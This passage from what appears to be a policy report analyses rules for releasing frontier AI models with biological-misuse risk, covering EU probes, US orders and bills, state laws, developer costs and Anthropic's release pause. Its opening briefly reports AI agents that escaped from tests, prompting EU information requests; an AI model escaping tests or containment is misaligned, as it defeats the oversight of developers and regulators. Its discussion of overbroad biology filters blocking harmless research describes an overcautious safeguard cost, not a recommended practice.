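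According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the escaped agents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. They had not opened as of December 6. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption.

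The investigations would concern agents that escaped from tests, not biological misuse, but they could settle how much the AI Office may ask about a model before its release. They could also take up much of the office's limited capacity. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover the full range of risks. She was thinking mainly of fundamental rights, but her point also applies to biology, because a model released after a weak biological assessment may cause no visible incident until someone exploits it.

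## United States: voluntary review, state laws and proposals to block releases

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's duty to assess biological risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model law published on December 4, 2026, by a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, notes that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. The federal government relies instead on voluntary review, which has so far focused on hacking. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to block a dangerous model, and at least two of the proposals would also override state laws.

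### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
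3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the NSA found a model alarming, it could warn the developer, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

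The order doesn't mention biology. A model qualifies for review only through its hacking abilities, so a specialised biological model that can't hack wouldn't qualify. Officials with access to a general model could presumably also test its biological capabilities, but the order doesn't direct them to.

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but said nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists'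 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described a classified assessment of cyber capabilities, with no public definition of the models it covers.

There is no public sign that the government has added biology to this review, but the framework is secret and may contain more than officials have described. The government tests models' biological abilities separately, through voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

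Another gap is that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This exemption is easier to defend for a review of the best hacking abilities, which open models don't yet match. It would be a poor rule for biology, where a model can be dangerous without being the best available.

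It is easier to justify keeping the test questions secret than the rules about which models qualify and what happens next, because publishing those rules would mostly help developers prepare. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

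In addition to seeking voluntary review, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The government may therefore restrict a model even though the June order includes no formal power to block releases, and companies can't look up in the order when that might happen or how they could object.

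### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page accord at the White House. It focused on four voluntary steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against unintended access to systems.

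Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee it. None of the reported steps commits a company to run a biological test, meet a threshold or delay a launch. The auditors would report to the company's own board, and a company that ignored them would face no stated penalty.

An audit of controls also differs from an evaluation of a model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every biological test its policy requires and that the right people read the results, without judging whether the tests were good. The accord is more specific about company governance than the 2023 White House commitments, but only the commitments named biology as a subject for testing.

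The signatories seem to regard the accord as a first step. It states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

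California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, test models against them, use outside evaluators and use the results in release decisions. By the time they launch a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

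SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing it anyway could violate the law. But SB 53 doesn't prescribe a biological test or set a score that would block a model's release, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it honestly and release the model.

The duty is only as strict as the framework, which the developer can rewrite if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. The publication requirement weakens this incentive a little, because outsiders can see when a company replaces a precise promise with a vague one.

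New York almost went further and set a true condition on release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological weapons. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would have had to decide later what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban.

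New York's amended law closely follows California's. Large developers must publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

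### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The page showed no further action as of September 9.

It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that increase with the developer's size:

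| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish risk assessments at release; report incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue; at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue; at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

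A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the official to take more efficient training methods into account. This is odd, because more efficient training lets a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

#### How it defines biological risk

The bill uses the same casualty and damage levels as SB 53. It covers help with a biological weapon if that help is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

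This wording leaves out some of what researchers mean by uplift. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices may have done better partly because models found the right published source for them. If a model did the same for someone planning an attack, the developer could argue that the model gave only public information. It would be harder to make that argument about advice on why a particular experiment failed, since no web page contains that advice.

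The bill also doesn't settle whether regulators should measure risk against the internet or against everything already on the market. The exclusion doesn't count what other AI models offer, so a developer couldn't use it to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same one. But help that a competitor's free chatbot already gives is arguably "publicly available", which would put it outside the definition anyway.

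#### How safe is safe enough

Licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The EU approach instead lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Developers couldn't change the verifiers' standard, but it is surprisingly permissive.

In an invented example, a model brings $5 billion a year in benefits, and its weak biological filters leave a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model would meet the standard even if a better filter costing $10 million could remove most of the risk. A law that compares total benefits with total risk can therefore allow a lot of avoidable danger from a very useful model. A requirement to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably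 practical would avoid this.

Verifiers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations. Under the bill, a developer would face fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but later regulations would determine when it has to follow the recommendations.

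The reports also wouldn't have to coincide with releases. OpenAI launched at least four flagship models between April and November 2026, so several could be released between two six-monthly reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a significant change to a model, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for the result before launching.

A verifier could subcontract the biological work to specialists, but they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, which could exclude some of the best qualified. SecureBio, for example, earns licence fees from the developers whose models it tests, and might have to give up that income to take part.

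#### Emergency orders

The bill's main power to block a release is separate from these routine checks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

An order could apply only to some users, purposes or ways of offering a model, or only while certain safeguards are missing. For instance, the Secretary could allow a launch but limit advanced biological help to vetted institutions until the developer fixes its filters. Such partial limits fit the evidence on biological misuse much better than a choice between full release and none.

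The procedure would work like this if the Secretary acted shortly before a launch:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem and respond |
| By day 10 | The developer can request a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary decides the case and must show that adequate evidence supports the order |
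| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 90 days after the final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. The two orders together could hold back a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

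Before a final order, developers could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could review the final order, but would overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would therefore defer considerably to the Secretary's scientific judgement.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under those definitions, a model that already gives dangerous help could qualify even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. A developer would surely argue for the narrower, ordinary meaning, that an attack is about to happen, which almost no pre-release test could show.

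Even on the broader reading, the government has the burden of proof. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger, but that sort of finding would probably not be enough for a final order. Before making a final finding, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods that the department had published. If the department had published none for biology, the Secretary wouldn't need a technical assessment, so the lack of agreed tests could make an order easier to issue but harder to defend.

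An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use another power to make a company suspend a model for that reason, as it apparently did with Anthropic. This would protect companies from improvised orders and give the public a written explanation, though officials could redact sensitive parts.

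### Other proposals to control releases

In the Senate, John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks on September 14. The bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

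Cruz has said the talks concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so biology would be central to this bill. But the negotiators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Any developer whose system crossed a set level of computing power would have to take part before putting it on the market. The department's laboratories have experience of weapons research and classified work, which would help it test systems on dangerous subjects.

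A law could require developers to take part in testing without requiring their models to pass. Mandatory participation would guarantee that the government sees a model in time, which voluntary agreements can't do. But without a rule about unacceptable results, officials could find a serious biological danger and still have to persuade the developer to act on it.

The Future of Life Institute's model act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Its stated reasons include AI help with chemical and biological weapons.

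*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, goes furthest. It would make every developer pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place, and would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A biological test would be one part of a much larger approval system.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | What could stop a release | Status |
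|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | In two House committees (September 2026) |
| Senate talks | Those with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | A government decision, open to challenge in court | No published text (September 2026) |
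| Hawley and Blumenthal | Above a set level of computing power | Department of Energy | Failure to take part in testing | Proposed in 2025; not law |
| Future of Life Institute | Systems that pose severe threats | Independent testers | Lack of testing, or a ban on the type of system | Model text (December 2026) |
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI | A new federal agency | A pause until review rules exist | Proposed; not law |

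The proposals differ most in what happens if nobody acts. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Senate plan, a developer can release its model unless the government intervenes, while the other three block release until testing has taken place or a review process exists. When the biological evidence is ambiguous, that default may decide whether the model is released, as the burden of proof does in company policies.

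### The fight over state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, so supporters of a single national standard have turned to Congress.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in June that an early draft of the House proposal, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have stopped states from passing laws aimed at AI model development. States couldn't have required developers to test models before releasing them, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised the draft.

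The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for users of AI and child-protection laws. State attorneys general could receive some of the federal reports and sue developers for certain violations of the federal law.

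The bill's text may not do everything its sponsors intend. SB 53's obligations arguably aren't "new", because that law was in force before the bill existed. A simple state ban on releasing models with an unreasonable biological risk, like the one New York dropped, might survive the federal law because it wouldn't require disclosure, an audit or a report. The federal law could then, oddly, remove the states' mild transparency rules but leave them free to adopt a much stricter one.

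In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters said the bill would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard" while sparing smaller innovators. This argument has some merit because a model released online is available in every state at once. It is weaker against the current state laws, which are so similar that one good biological assessment could probably satisfy both California and New York.

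The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of an earlier federal proposal, warned that Congress might displace state laws before a federal system was working to replace them. The FRONTIER Act would create such a gap, because its limits on state law would apply as soon as it passed, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange an audit. Verification might not start until a year after the first verifier with room for clients received a licence, and the government would have to write the licensing rules before issuing any licences.

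Developers would have to publish risk reports at release from the start. But for up to a year, California might be unable to enforce a duty to follow a published framework, and the federal version would not yet apply. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement applies.

### Binding standards or voluntary review

One argument for voluntary review is that even cyber and CBRN capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out. If a law written in 2024 had set a maximum score on a virology benchmark, every leading model would now exceed it, including those whose safeguards work well. Under a voluntary scheme, officials and companies could have replaced the test.

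Supporters also worry about falling behind China, and the White House order describes heavy regulation as a threat to American innovation. These concerns are a better argument against slow approval than against testing. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days. A mandatory test of that length would be unlikely to decide a technological race, though a pause until a new agency exists might.

Cooperation is another advantage. The Congressional Research Service suggests that companies that join the federal review may work more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies, although they may also face more probing questions about their models. Developers might answer more openly when officials can't use the answers to block a product. In return, officials can offer developers help on biology from colleagues with classified knowledge.

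But the developers with the most to hide can stay out of the voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a danger if major developers decline to participate, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short. The exemption for open-weight models already looks like a case of the criteria covering too few models. A company can also withdraw when a test becomes inconvenient, which is when a release condition would matter.

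A binding rule would remove that option and protect careful developers from competitors who skip the tests. It wouldn't necessarily make anyone act on a bad result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary "may", rather than must, issue an order. A Secretary who feared the economic or political consequences of stopping a popular American model could choose not to act.

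Conversely, officials could use a vague biological concern against a company they dislike. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November 2026 that staff at CAISSI, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The reported request makes it harder to trust government testers as neutral judges, especially if their findings could shut down a product, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

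The present voluntary system has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is there to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, so the same arrangement would suit biology.

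Congress could also make some parts of the process binding and leave others flexible. In the research on biological testing, there is much stronger evidence for requiring developers to give qualified testers early access and to publish the main results than for setting a fixed passing score. An emergency power to block releases could then cover the rare cases where the danger is clear. Klobuchar's condition for a Senate deal resembles the early-access requirement, since she wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

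## Costs and competitive effects for developers

Developers pay for tests and safeguards to meet a release condition, whether it is set by law or by their own policy. They may also launch later, turn away some legitimate users and publish information that could embarrass them. Public figures exist for only some of these costs, and no public estimate covers the total.

### What each part costs

The cost of testing is the easiest to estimate. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but with 153 participants it was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 640 people, and would cost about $8 million if the cost grew in proportion to the number of participants. Companies don't publish what they spend on their own biological tests.

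Safeguards can cost much more than evaluations, because a developer pays to run them on every exchange. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers that block bioweapons content accounted for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. If running a model costs half of the revenue it brings in, the classifiers cost 2.5% of revenue, or $25 million on sales of $1 billion. The 5% figure is Anthropic's own and excludes the cost of the staff who build and update the classifiers.

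The cost of delay depends on how long a new model stays ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had replaced it twice by November 9, so each of the first two versions was the newest for about 11 weeks on average. A six-week delay would take up more than half of that time. The price per million input tokens also fell by a fifth over those five months, from $10 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to $8 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No developer has published how much revenue it lost by waiting.

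Testing doesn't necessarily delay a launch. SecureBio's 18 days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra overlapped with OpenAI's final changes to the model. Waiting for better safeguards takes longer. Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, which also caught harmless questions, because waiting for a more precise one would have held up general access "by weeks or months".

Constantin reported that, at launch, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic said that its safeguards, including those for other subjects, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so this average hides the effect on biologists, for whom the rate could have been close to 100%. Some of the blocked subjects are also medically valuable. The blood-pressure drug captopril,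 for example, came from toxins in snake venom. Nobody has published an estimate of how much research scientists lost or postponed.

Safeguards can also lose developers customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This is one founder's account, and his users may find it easier than most customers to switch models because they use a routing service. Trusted access can win back some of the business. For example, biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of Fable 5.2 that has the same underlying model and price.

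Disclosing failures mainly hurts a company's reputation. The 11-month gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors made headlines because the company disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, as Constantin reported. In the same report, Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A company that had never looked for such a gap, or never published what it found, would have avoided the headlines. Unless all developers have to report such failures, the most open developer may look the worst.

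### Large firms, small firms and cut-offs

A trial costs the same for a small developer as for a large one, so testing takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. The table assumes two trials a year, the frequency METR suggested, at $1.9 million each.

| Annual revenue | Two trials as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 7.6% |
| $500 million | 0.76% |
| $5 billion | 0.08% |

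Building good filters requires specialists whom a small company may be unable to hire. The cost of running filters grows with use, so it favours large firms less.

Most of the American rules avoid the situation in the top row of the table by setting revenue thresholds. California's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would reserve its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion. The EU's duties for the most advanced models depend on computing power and capability, so a company with little revenue and one very large training run has the same basic duties as Google. Start-ups that build products on another company's model don't pay for these tests, but that model's filters also apply to their products, which may burden a biotechnology start-up more than paying for the tests would.

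Exempting small developers from testing gives companies just below the cut-off a reason to stay there, and a small developer can still make a dangerous model. The exemption makes sense if frontier biological abilities require frontier budgets, but it becomes harder to defend as those abilities get cheaper to develop. Legislators could instead require testing for every model above a capability threshold and use public money to pay for smaller developers' tests.

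### Do incumbents want these rules to keep rivals out?

When Amodei called in September 2026 for a slower pace at the frontier, Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". *dario, please!* (POP RDI; RET;, 2026) argued that the real goal was to regulate open-weight models and win the leading companies an exemption from competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to accusations of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit the companies they govern.

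If incumbents wanted to exclude small rivals, they would have little reason to support rules that exempt those rivals. Anthropic supported SB 53, which places most of its duties on large companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Amodei said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He has since proposed mandatory testing of frontier models by government agencies or licensed organisations. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he also proposed letting the government block releases that present an unacceptable risk. Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies affected.

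Anthropic's draft bill was milder than Amodei's essays. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety, complained that the leaked draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to create "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

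The draft is reasonable evidence of self-interest, but it doesn't fit the accusation about excluding rivals well. A company that expected to pass the tests and wanted its competitors to fail would make models easier to block. The draft makes them harder to block, which protects every company with a model to sell. The industry is also divided. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had drawn opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

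The accusation that these conditions favor incumbents is more convincing for open-weight models. If a release condition requires filters that users can't remove, no open-weight developer can meet it once its model is dangerous enough to need them, however much it spends. Open-weight developers also give away models that compete with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so a strict biological condition could remove some of the incumbents' cheapest competition, even if nobody intended that. This objection isn't decisive, because the lack of enforceable safeguards also makes open-weight models worrying. But the gain to incumbents is a good reason to have someone other than them set the threshold. So far the US government has treated open models more leniently, reportedly exempting them from its voluntary review.

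*dario, please!* also complains that Anthropic restricts biology for everyone else while hiring biologists and setting up laboratories to make its own discoveries. The post gives no evidence that the filters exist to favour Anthropic's research, and Anthropic does let outside biomedical organisations apply for fewer restrictions. Still, a company that does biological research and also decides which other researchers get its best model has a conflict of interest. An independent body could vet the applicants instead.

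### What happens when a rival releases first

A promise to hold back becomes harder to keep once a rival offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Some companies have planned for this in their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model there without comparable protections. OpenAI may do this only if:

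- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The policy under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 had a similar exception. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case to the US government for regulation. Version 3.4 of the policy, now in force, no longer commits Anthropic to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, so the company has less need for an exception. Calvin writes that the rewritten policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

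#### The case for counting only marginal risk

If a rival's public model already gives novices some piece of dangerous help, a company that restricts its new model to withhold the same help prevents little harm, because novices can use the rival's model. The company's users still lose all the benefits of the new model. In the earlier formula for when to restrict a model, *H* shrinks to the harm that this release would add, while *C*, the loss from restricting a safe model, stays the same. Restriction then makes sense only if the model is much more likely to be dangerous than the formula would otherwise require.

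A developer can argue that its release adds little risk because a rival's model already offers comparable help. This argument is sound if the two models are substitutes, but that is hard to establish. Two models can make different mistakes on the same question, and someone with access to both can compare their answers. A company that monitors its users may also catch someone whom the rival would miss. The least strict model on SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark answered nearly every prompt it should have refused, so if an answer of any quality counted as comparable help, every developer could already claim that its release adds almost no risk.

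#### How standards could fall together

In a hypothetical market, every company's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. One company weakens its filters to 90%, and a second, which has promised to stay stricter than its rivals, moves to 91%. Then a cheaper competitor arrives with filters that stop only 70%, and the first two move to 71%. The second company has kept its promise, and each change looked modest compared with what was already on the market. But the share of dangerous requests that gets past the first two companies' filters has risen from 1% to 29%.

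OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent a gradual weakening of safeguards only if the company compared each change with the original level of protection. If it compared each change with the market just before that change, every change could meet the condition while overall protection declined. Evaluators face the same problem when they choose a baseline for measuring uplift.

Amodei warned in January 2026 of a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies cut their costs by removing their classifiers. The table gives one company's payoff in an invented two-company example. Each company earns 100 if neither has classifiers. Classifiers cost a company 5, and a company without them takes business worth 10 from one that has them. Each company's classifiers also reduce the risk of a disaster, and that reduction is worth 10 to each company.

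| | Rival keeps its filters | Rival drops its filters |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its filters | 115 | 95 |
| Company drops its filters | 120 | 100 |

The company gains 5 by dropping its filters, whatever its rival does. If both companies drop their filters, each ends up with 100 instead of 115.

The example also suggests a better argument for clauses about rivals. A company that drops its filters gets 120 until the other company responds, then 100. If it knows from a published policy that the other company may respond, it has a reason to keep its filters and the 115. This could work between a few companies that watch each other closely and expect to compete for years. It would not deter a developer that never planned to have filters, and that developer could set off the whole decline.

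### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches after finding that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei didn't specify in the statement which kinds of misuse the classifiers failed to stop. Biological misuse is plausible because Fable's main safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, but the weakness could be in cybersecurity alone.

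Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. The separate pause on releases has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve.

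The pause probably costs Anthropic less than a ban on selling its best model would. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to all users three weeks before the announcement, so the pause delayed upgrades but left that model available. Amodei called the company's delays costly but gave no amount. He described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

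A model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland, a member of the group, thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the effect is that small, the delay may not set Anthropic back much against its rivals either. A pause on releases could set it back more, because sales lost to a competitor during the pause may not return afterwards.

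Rivals had supported a slowdown in principle. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of some of the largest AI companies had backed Amodei's September essay. OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. On the day Amodei announced the pause, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's solitary pause, such limits would slow every company that accepted them. A week after Amodei's announcement, it was too early to tell whether any rival would hold back a model.

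One company probably can't wait for long. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Johnson reported that Amodei had also suggested Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it. If the filters take much longer to fix than expected, Anthropic will have to choose between lowering its standard for them and losing its place in the market.

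### When caution pays

Responsible practices may also benefit the companies that adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which such practices attract good staff and competitors then copy the practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

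This account comes from a chief executive with an obvious interest in it, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might name a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. He also objected that a company that has to stay near the front to influence its rivals also pushes them to go faster.

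Customers are likely to reward safety features that protect them more than biological safeguards, which mostly protect people who aren't customers. A bank that buys a coding assistant benefits if the assistant protects its data, but gains hardly anything from a filter on virology questions. A certificate for biological safeguards might still appeal to hospitals, drug companies and governments, which would look bad if their supplier's model contributed to an attack. But evaluators haven't agreed on how to judge such safeguards, so a certificate would mean little at present. Nobody has published evidence that one would increase sales.

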